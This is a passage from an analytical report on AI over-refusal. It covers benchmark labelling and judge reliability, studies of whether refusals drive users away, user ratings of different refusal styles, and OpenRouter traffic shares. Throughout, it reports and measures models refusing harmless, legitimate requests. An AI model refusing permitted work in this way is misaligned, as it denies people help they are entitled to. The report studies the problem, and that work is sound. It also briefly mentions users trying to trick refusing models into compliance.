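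The robot study suggests how the findings fit together. The correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal was −0.89 within the Claude family and −0.82 within the Gemini family, although each family had only seven models. Models from one vendor probably share much of their training, so they have a similar ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They differ mainly in how cautious they are, like the filter in the invented example when the vendor moves its threshold. Models from different vendors also differ in that ability, and a model that is better at telling the requests apart can have lower rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

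OR-Bench has examples of each. The last version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 12.7% of the hard prompts, down from 57.4% for the earliest one tested, but it rejected only 62% of toxic prompts, so OpenAI had mostly exchanged one error for the other. GPT-4o later refused 6.7% of the hard prompts, and the GPT-4 family was much safer than the last GPT-3.5-turbo. In the biology test, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each beat GPT-5.4 Mini on both f and h. A vendor under pressure to refuse less can therefore maintain protection if it can improve its training or its filters.

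### Who decides what is harmless?

OR-Bench labels its prompts by a vote of three models. Cui and colleagues checked the vote against expert labels and found that it passed 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic. Across 80,000 prompts, that is roughly 1,450, which is more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset consists of prompts that several models refused, so it probably contains a disproportionate share of these mistakes, and some of the "over-refusals" on it may have been correct.

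Cui and colleagues also considered Claude-3-opus as a voter but dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. "Harmless" in OR-Bench therefore partly means that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google labelled a prompt harmless, and a vendor that defines harm differently gets a worse score. But the method didn't simply favour the voters, since Gemini-1.5-pro was one and still refused 88% of the hard subset.

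A model's rank can depend heavily on which requests are labelled as harmful. Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Their main ranking treats the requests about listed toxins and germs as the ones to refuse. One of those requests is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin and might be useful as a treatment. On this ranking, Nemotron 3 Super scores 0.06 and is in the bottom half. If the 15 openly harmful requests are the standard instead, it scores 0.89 and ranks third. The openly harmful requests seem the better standard for judging over-refusal, because the toxin requests still have a legitimate research setting.

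J also weights both error rates equally. If 1% of a vendor's requests are harmful, a rise of one percentage point in f affects 99 times as many requests as the same rise in h. But one harmful answer can do far more damage than one needless refusal, so no fixed weighting suits every use.

Automatic judges add more uncertainty, especially about harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different vendors judge the same replies. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. The judges disagreed most about replies that combined a warning with partial help. Researchers can therefore measure over-refusal quite consistently once they have fixed the labels, but a claim that harmful compliance stayed the same depends heavily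 on which model judges the replies. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that refuses less has corrected its over-refusal or weakened its safeguards.

Something similar happened when SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with the much cheaper Grok-4.1-fast as its judge. The overall share of complete replies barely changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 27.1% to 20.8% on the same replies. The new judge comes from xAI, whose models compete for first place in the ranking. SpeechMap published its comparison of the candidate judges and chose on cost and accuracy, so there is no sign of favouritism, but a judge from a company whose models aren't in the ranking would be easier to trust.

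### Choosing a model from these tests

SpeechMap and Nous Research's test could badly mislead a buyer who wants a model for customer service or office work. Models score highest on both by writing nearly anything, which a company doesn't want from its help desk. Choosing by SORRY-Bench could instead lead the buyer to a model that refuses to help customers. Most recent models would look equally good on XSTest, and OR-Bench's published results cover models from 2023 and 2024.

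The biology test would help a laboratory that designs proteins but would mislead almost everyone else. Even that laboratory would need more than the averages, because refusal rates vary by task. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Averages can also hide which users are refused most. Of the harmless prompts in one set about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

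Most of these tests also send a model one short message at a time. Customers send long conversations and files, which Anthropic's classifiers also scan, so a model could do well on every test above and still block an engineer who uploads a server log.

Small tests can't detect the differences in refusal rate that can change which model a router picks. In the earlier example, cutting refusals from 2% to 1% was enough to win back a whole category of traffic. With 250 prompts per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. A buyer would need roughly 1,200 harmless requests per model before the difference reached twice its standard error. A company that already uses AI models can take those requests from its own records, which also avoids the need for artificial prompts.

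## Do people leave a model that refuses them?

When a router replaces a model that refuses, the model's vendor loses the request immediately. A person who reads a refusal, however, may complain and carry on, end the conversation, or move their work to another vendor. The original vendor is certain to lose business only if the person moves. Several studies have measured how much people dislike refusals, and Kireyev measured how often refusals end conversations. No published study seems to have tracked how many customers change vendors because of refusals.

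### Separating the refusal from the prompt

In chat logs, people are often less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the refusal may not be the reason. Models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an open-weight chatbot from 2023, the share of users who sent another message was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal. Once Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

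A vendor could test whether refusals make people leave by having its model answer a random half of the requests it would normally refuse, but this would mean answering some harmful requests on purpose. Companies that only buy access to a model can't run this experiment.

Kireyev found a natural experiment instead. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo opened with the same request for an *Encanto* episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance largely decided which conversation got the answer, much as random assignment would in a planned experiment.

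The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds chats from a demonstration website in 2023, and WildChat holds chats with a free service that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev started with 354,127 conversations across 15 models and kept those whose opening prompt got more than a minimal risk score from OpenAI's moderation filter. An AI model judged whether each first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message.

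Exact duplicates are too rare to base the whole analysis on. One of Kireyev's methods pairs refused prompts with answered ones that have nearly the same meaning and risk score, but it drops conversations without a close match. The main estimate keeps every conversation. It starts with a statistical model, fitted to the answered conversations, that predicts from the prompt how likely a user is to continue. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the model predicted a 29% chance that the user would send another message if GPT-4-Turbo had answered. The user left, so that conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. Averaging these differences over all refused conversations gives a first estimate of the effect.

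The predictions may be wrong, so the method also checks them against the answered conversations and subtracts the error it finds:

effect = average of (Y − m) over refused conversations − weighted average of (Y − m) over answered conversations

Here Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, and m is the predicted chance of another message after an answer. Each answered conversation has the weight e/(1 − e), where e is the predicted chance of a refusal. This gives the most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse, because they resemble the refused ones. The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it will be accurate if either m or e is correct.

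### How often refusals end conversations

Kireyev made 19 estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations, and 13 were precise enough to interpret. In the table, "general" means a sample of WildChat's ordinary traffic, and "risky" means a sample that Kireyev selected for its risky prompts. The analysis uses only the risky prompts in both samples.

| Model | Conversations | Change in share who continue (points) | 95% interval |
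|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
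| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven of the 13 show a loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six show no distinguishable effect, but how much loss they can rule out varies. For GPT-4.1-mini, a loss of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely. For GPT-4o-mini on the risky sample, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to more than 11 points.

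Most people whom a model refused would have left anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that about 27% of the users refused by the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo would have sent another message if it had answered, and about 14% did so after the refusal. The refusals therefore drove away roughly half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

The loss per refusal fell across the three GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. Later versions may have refused more tactfully, or their users may have grown used to refusals. The intervals overlap so much that the fall could also be due to chance. The loss per refusal doesn't follow the refusal rate, which rose from 11% to 42% on the riskiest tenth of prompts and then fell to 26%.

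Refusals lowered the share of GPT-4o users who continued by 7.6 points in the general sample and 2.9 points in the risky one. Kireyev checked that both samples used the same version of the model, and he concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are. This seems right, but the gap between the samples is smaller in relative terms, because users in the risky sample rarely continued even after an answer. As a share of the users who would have continued, the loss was about 42% in the general sample and 29% in the risky one.

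If a model refuses 2% of such requests and each refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 points, then 1,000 requests lead to 20 refusals and two conversations that end early because of them. A fallback list that caught all 20 refusals would send all 20 requests to another model. At least in the short run, a refusal is therefore much less likely to end a person's conversation than to make a router switch models.

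### What staying and leaving mean

Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Kireyev had a model classify the messages that people sent next. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, another 20% tried to trick or pressure the refusing model into complying, and only 10% moved to a new topic. Kireyev argues that refusals therefore reduce satisfied use by at least as much as the table shows.

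GPT-3.5-turbo's positive figure seems to come from this persistence. In that sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in the cases Kireyev checked, the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. When he matched only prompts from different users, the effect fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

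A user who leaves a conversation may still be using the same model. Someone who opens a new chat and pastes in the same prompt counts as having left the old one. In Kireyev's example from the GPT-4-Turbo log, one user sent an identical prompt twice in the same month. The model refused in one conversation, which ended there, and answered in the other, which continued. Some of the losses in the table could be people starting again with the same model.

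Leaving may sometimes be a good result. A person who closes the chat to phone a helpline would look the same in Kireyev's data as one who gives up on getting help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), as its authors describe it, draws on 16 interviews and a survey of 53 people about refusals in mental health support, and covers referrals to other help and what happens afterwards.

### How far the estimates reach

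The estimates would be wrong if something that Kireyev didn't measure affected both the model's reply and the user's next move. For instance, a prompt might contain a jailbreak phrase that the model recognises but the similarity measure misses. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden factor would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold between matched prompts to overturn the matched comparison. The other seven are more fragile. The estimates also depend on which AI judge does the labelling. With a different one, the losses for the three GPT-4 versions shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points but remained clear, while Vicuna-13b's fell to 1.8 points and became indistinguishable from zero.

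The newest model in the table, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025. The estimates for the Claude models and Llama-2-13b-chat were too imprecise to include. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers. The method therefore works worst on the strictest models. It would probably also work poorly with safety classifiers, because it relies on chance variation in whether the same prompt is refused, and a classifier that gives the same verdict every time has no such variation.

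The findings may also not apply to other users. Both collections come from research-oriented sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products. An engineer with a deadline might leave sooner, or might persist because the work has to get done. The estimates also cover only English prompts with some sign of risk, and they combine over-refusals with justified refusals, so we can't tell from them whether people react differently to the two.

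### Dislike is stronger than disengagement

Refusals do much worse in user votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons and lost or tied the rest. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8% overall, and only 4% against ordinary answers.

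Refusals for technical reasons, such as a lack of live data, won 16% of the time. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and content of the replies, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. People apparently accept technical refusals more readily, perhaps because an ethical refusal can sound like an accusation.

Voters rarely preferred a refusal, even when the prompt was risky. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the prompt was flagged and 7% when it wasn't. They won 15% of the time when the prompt was flagged as seeking help with illegal activity, still well below the 36% for ordinary answers. A router trained on such votes would learn to avoid refusals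 of both flagged and unflagged prompts.

But a vote is weak evidence of whether someone would leave a model, because an Arena voter already has a second reply on the same screen and loses nothing by choosing it.

### Better refusals without more harmful answers

Part of the dislike comes from how a model refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 people in the US rated 3,840 replies. Each participant asked a chatbot neutral questions while playing someone with a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant playing either an IT specialist or a would-be hacker asked how companies prevent network intrusions. The chatbot gave a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal.

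The table shows how far each kind moved the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Vague, general information | −1.41 | +1.11 | −1.21 |

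Giving a reason for a refusal raised both satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by about 0.8 points over a flat refusal. A vendor can usually give a reason without helping an attacker. Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference to their satisfaction, so people playing the hacker liked full answers too.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague reply, which they call partial compliance. It avoids the harmful details and did less than half the damage of a flat refusal, but it doesn't disclose that the model is withholding something. The participants were playing a role and had no real task, so unlike real customers, they didn't have to discover later that the answer was useless. The angry reaction to Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests that people mind vagueness far more once they learn that it is deliberate. A reply that gives the safe general information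 and states what it leaves out seems better, though this experiment didn't test it.

Training may currently favor blunter replies. Zheng and colleagues also ran the replies through six automated graders of the kind developers use to train models. The graders often ranked partial compliance last, and several scored flat refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious.

Data from real use also suggest that wording matters. Kireyev split the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo's refusals by length and found that the shorter half reduced continuation by 16.6 points and the longer half by 9.6. In Pasch's vote data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often. Neither researcher randomized length, and a longer refusal may contain a useful alternative as well as kinder wording. The intervals around Kireyev's two estimates also overlap. This evidence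 is therefore weaker than the evidence from Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

Explaining refusals may not make users more satisfied if a model refuses too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that included zero, two or four refusals. Some participants saw only a bare refusal, while others were also told briefly that the system lacked information or had found conflicting information. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance.

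These refusals came from a lack of knowledge, and Pasch's results suggest that people would take safety refusals worse. Still, the experiment bears on whether one bad reply damages a product's reputation. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Their overall rating of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, didn't differ detectably between the groups. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop. People with a strong desire for definite answers rated the refusing systems lower, by about 0.4 points.

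A vendor can therefore probably recover some goodwill by explaining its justified refusals, without answering any additional harmful requests. It would gain most if it also reduced over-refusal, so that the remaining refusals were rare enough for the explanations to help. Better explanations would not affect a fallback list, which would switch to another model however politely the first one refused.

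### Changing vendors

Many people already have another model at hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 services, and that only 17.6% had used just one. Most of them can easily take a refused question to another service. They may also keep the original subscription, in which case the vendor loses only some of their requests.

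Habit and stored context discourage people from leaving a model entirely. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used different models for different tasks, but some stayed with a model because it already knew their circumstances. One kept using Gemini for hobbies because a new model would have to learn about their interests, such as birds. Neither study isolated refusals as a reason for switching.

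Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress. Long-term abandonment is closer to losing a customer than an unfinished conversation is, but a failure to make progress isn't the same as a refusal. Customers who give up on the chatbot may also phone the bank instead.

Apart from customers who reported switching after Claude Fable 5's launch, the nearest evidence on changing vendors is a simulation. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to estimate which model people would choose for safe and risky prompts, given each model's chance of refusing, and then calculated how different refusal policies would affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open-source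 models compete for risky prompts. The simulation suggests that if every vendor had to follow the same refusal policy, the market could become more concentrated in the proprietary models' favor.

These market shares come from votes, and a voter doesn't have to cancel a subscription or rewrite any software. A vendor could get better evidence by randomly varying how it explains justified refusals across its customer accounts, then comparing cancellations and spending several months later. That would measure only the part of the loss that depends on wording, but the vendor wouldn't have to answer any harmful requests.

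## Do router traffic shares favour models that refuse less?

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, which gives indirect evidence of whether customers prefer models that refuse less. Since mid-2025 its traffic has shifted from US models to Chinese ones, many of them open-weight. Customers may partly be avoiding refusals, but price and improving quality explain the shift better. Refusals probably matter most in a few uses such as roleplay.

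### Current shares

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of those tokens (53%). The other three were American and handled 19 trillion (9%). The remaining 38% went to models below ninth place. The total US share was therefore between 9%, if none of those models were American, and 47%, if all of them were.

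Counting one more model can substantially change the reported fall in usage. For the following week, EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) put US usage at 13.9 trillion tokens, down 27%, while Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026) put it at 18.3 trillion, down only 5%. EconoTimes apparently counted nine models and Liu ten.

Liu also reports shares of requests, which differ greatly from shares of tokens. In the latest week, four US vendors received 46.9% of text requests and four Chinese vendors 43.9%, although the Chinese models in the top ten processed more than six times as many tokens as the US ones. Request shares are better evidence about refusals, because models refuse requests rather than tokens. A refusal also produces little text, and if it stops an agent, it removes the tokens that the agent's later steps would have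 used. Refusing can therefore lower a vendor's token share even if the customer stays.

### The fall in the US share

Aubakirova and colleagues found that proprietary models from outside China averaged 70% of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13%, and other open-weight models 13.7%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% by July 2026. These figures are shares of all traffic.

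The weekly press counts since then cover only the top-ranked models. They come from Yicai Global, whose September count is in *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026); from Chu, in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026); and from Liu.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) |
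| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.4 (58%) | 21.3 (9%) |

The July figure of 23% and the December figure of 9% are not directly comparable, because the December figure leaves out every US model below the top ten. The earlier fall from 70% to 23% is more reliable, since the definitions differ only slightly and not enough to explain a drop of that size. Customers outside China also contributed to the shift. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that puts Chinese models' share of US companies' usage at roughly 60% in July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

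US vendors lost share without losing traffic. The whole platform processed 7.2 trillion tokens in the week to 24 November 2025. A year later, three US models alone processed 2.7 times that amount. Since September, the leading US models have stayed at around 20 trillion tokens a week while the platform's total has almost doubled. DeepSeek accounted for about three quarters of that growth. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, its two leading models grew from about 18 trillion tokens a week in early September to about 99 trillion in early December.

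Fallback lists can't explain much of the fall in US models' share from 70% to 23%. For fallbacks alone to cause it, US models would have had to refuse about two thirds of their traffic. If refusals caused the shift, it must have been mainly because developers responded by changing their default models.

Developers who did so don't seem to have picked the most permissive vendors. SpeechMap ranked xAI and Mistral first and second among companies for willingness to write controversial texts, yet neither had a model in November's top nine. Chen's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 among the nine. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless requests in Weidener and colleagues' biology test.

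Chinese models vary just as much. In the same test, DeepSeek V3.2 refused none of the harmless requests and Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all. DeepSeek-V3 also refused about a third of the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism in restrictive jurisdictions. Such refusals probably reduced DeepSeek's traffic only slightly, because programming made up about half of the platform's tokens in late 2025. The comparison is rough because these tests used older models and narrow sets of prompts, but it doesn't suggest that customers rank vendors by how rarely they refuse.

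### Roleplay

Roleplay, in which a model plays a character or helps tell a story, is a better place to look for an effect. Stories often contain sex or violence, so a strict model will refuse roleplay requests more often than ordinary programming requests.

The best public data come from Aubakirova and colleagues' study of more than 100 trillion tokens, though it didn't measure refusals. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had records of billions of requests over about two years. These included the model, the token counts and the customer's billing location, but not the text. To categorise requests, OpenRouter ran a Google classifier on up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. Customers had opted in to this in return for a discount, so people with very private conversations may be missing. The category data start in May 2025.

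Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight models' tokens. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment together often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's traffic, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's. Proprietary models' share of roleplay fell from roughly 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year, while that of open-weight models from outside China rose from about 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract this traffic partly because content filters restrict them less.

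That is plausible, but price could also explain much of the pattern. The study places roleplay among the cheaper uses, at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the models used for roleplay and translation have considerably lower benchmark scores than those used for programming. Models seldom have a reason to refuse a translation, so translation customers presumably choose weaker models because they are cheap and good enough. Roleplay customers could be choosing them for the same reason.

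Low refusal rates don't guarantee roleplay traffic. Several Qwen models almost never refused harmless prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, but programming made up 40–60% of Qwen's tokens on OpenRouter.

OpenRouter could test this more directly with data it already has. About 58% of roleplay tokens were for role-playing games and 15% were for adult content. Both probably need similar models at similar prices, but adult content should trigger filters far more often. If permissiveness matters, open-weight models should have a clearly larger share of adult traffic than of game traffic. The study doesn't report that split. For now, price and modest quality requirements are enough to explain why cheap models do well in roleplay. Permissiveness may help explain why customers choose open-weight models over cheap closed ones such as Google's Gemini Flash.

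Aubakirova and colleagues also measured retention, counting a user as retained if they came back to the model in a later month. Most groups of new users shrank quickly. Retention was among the highest for people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of whom were still active in the fifth month. Every group that started with Llama 4 Maverick had poor retention. DeepSeek's models had no stable early group, though some of their users left and later returned.

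These retention results don't follow refusal rates. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused requests for political criticism more often than Llama 4 Maverick, for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. But people who stay with Claude are mostly programmers whose work it rarely refuses, and people whose work it does refuse may never have started using it. Retention figures therefore can't rule out that refusals affect which models people use.

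### Price, free offers and other explanations

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Customers moved heavily towards cheaper tokens in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compared the weeks of 5 January and 16 November and found that spending rose only 7.6-fold while token use rose 44-fold, because the average price per token fell 83%. Chen quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who also attributes the Chinese models' success to cost efficiency.

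Improved quality probably explains the timing of the shift to open-weight models. Price alone doesn't, since open-weight models were already much cheaper in 2025, when closed models still had most of the traffic. They also already had a reputation for permissiveness. Tunguz, an investor who tracks OpenRouter's data, notes that open-weight traffic jumps when new models come out. A developer may put up with a strict or expensive model until a cheaper one can do the job. Fewer refusals could then be an extra reason to switch, but traffic totals can't show how much they add.

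Free offers can move shares quickly. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025 and made it free in Roo Code, a popular coding application. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic. The open-weight share fell from 45% in August to 25% in December, which Demirer and colleagues partly attribute to xAI's popular closed models. Yet usage of Claude Sonnet 4 and the other leading models kept to its earlier trend, so the new model mostly added traffic. In early September 2026, free versions of two models were in OpenRouter's top ten, with 8.7 trillion tokens between them.

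Speed matters too, though less than price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and found that a 1% longer wait for the first token was associated with about 0.13% fewer tokens. A few large customers can also distort the totals. Aubakirova and colleagues traced most of a May 2025 spike in agents' tool use to a single account.

The shift to Chinese models began before Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Chinese models have led every week since about the beginning of May. In mid-April, Chinese vendors already had 52% of traffic among the top nine, up from 15% a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). The withdrawal may have added to their lead.

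### How easily customers switch

Customers adopt new models quickly, but they often stay with the same vendor. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that usage of a new model rises rapidly and levels off within weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Many of these customers apparently wanted something specific to Claude, so a few refusals would probably not have driven them away.

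Companies also tend to concentrate their work on one model. Demirer and colleagues had data on firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50%. Most of the firms using more than one model still put over 90% of their usage on a single model, which suggests that they were experimenting with the others.

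However, most of the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the data show how many models a firm used but not how many vendors. A firm that used one model on Azure and also bought Claude directly from Anthropic would still have counted as using one model.

Estimates of the response to price vary with what researchers compare:

- Demirer and colleagues compared different hosts of the same open-weight model, day by day. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's own software, which favors cheaper hosts unless the customer picks one.
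- Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. They didn't adjust for quality, and better models usually cost more, so this figure probably understates how much customers care about price.

Neither estimate shows how many customers would switch vendors to avoid a given refusal rate. Evidence on switching is thin even for price. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, but that was only a stated intention.

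Switching models is cheapest between conversations, when there is no cached history to lose. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and a Qwen model that didn't. Uncached input on the Qwen model cost about 20 times as much per token as cached input on the DeepSeek model, and the Qwen model split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Without the cache, processing 100,000 tokens cost 44% less on the Qwen model than on the DeepSeek model. A developer annoyed by a refusal can therefore avoid most of the cost of switching by waiting until the next task.

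### Tokens, revenue and the wider market

A vendor that loses token share may lose little money. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which used OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that open-weight models earned only about 15% of spending, and that their token share overstated their economic weight roughly threefold. Chen reports a similar contrast in writing software, the platform's largest spending category, where Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

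Revenue from an open-weight model may not go to its developer. Any company with enough computing power can host the model, and Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each. An American host can therefore earn the revenue from tokens processed by a DeepSeek model.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Demirer and colleagues cite public figures showing that Microsoft's Azure AI service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. OpenRouter took most of that year to process a similar number. Its figures exclude usage that customers buy directly from a vendor or through a cloud company, and consumer applications such as ChatGPT.

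OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies and application developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. They probably react to refusals more readily than a bank that has spent months approving one model. Developers who are happy with Claude may buy it directly from Anthropic, while those whose requests it often refuses have more reason to use OpenRouter. OpenRouter's traffic shares could therefore make permissive models look more popular than they are in the market as a whole.

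### How to isolate the effect of refusals

A better test would follow one model through a change in its filters while its price and abilities stayed the same. Suppose a vendor tightens a classifier that affects security work but leaves translation alone. The effect on traffic would be:

effect = change in the model's share of security requests − change in its share of translation requests

In an invented example, the model's share of security requests falls from 20% to 15%, while its share of translation requests falls from 20% to 18%. The estimated effect is −5 − (−2) = −3 percentage points. Subtracting the change in translation removes whatever affects both kinds of work equally, such as a general loss of interest in an ageing model. It wouldn't remove the effect of a rival launching a model especially good at security in the same week. The researchers should check that the two shares moved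 in parallel for some weeks before the change and that no single large customer drives the result.

OpenRouter could run this test on requests instead of tokens. It handled 8.16 billion text requests in the latest week, so a 0.25% sample would contain about 20 million. It should record both the model the customer asked for first and the model that answered. If a model's share of answers fell but its share of first choices didn't, fallbacks would be responsible. If both fell, developers would be changing their defaults, which is a much larger loss for the vendor. Researchers would also need to judge a sample of the refused prompts, with the customers' consent, to learn whether the vendor had lost legitimate work or harmful requests.

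The filters on Claude Fable 5 are a poor test case because the model was launched and withdrawn within June 2026. xAI's change to grok-4-fast's system prompt, which made the existing model far more willing to write controversial texts, is more promising. If the price stayed constant around when the prompt changed, OpenRouter could check whether grok-4-fast then gained more traffic in roleplay than in programming.

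## What happened in 2026 when leading models refused legitimate work?

Traffic totals can't isolate the effect of refusals, but two episodes in the summer of 2026 show it more directly. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on general sale, with filters that the company knew would block harmless requests. In July, Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model because commercial models refused to help them investigate a break-in.

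Hugging Face clearly switched because of refusals. Fable 5's refusals annoyed many people, but there is little sign that they moved much business to rivals. Afterwards, Anthropic tightened some filters, narrowed others, and offered vetted customers versions with fewer restrictions.

### Fable 5's filters at launch

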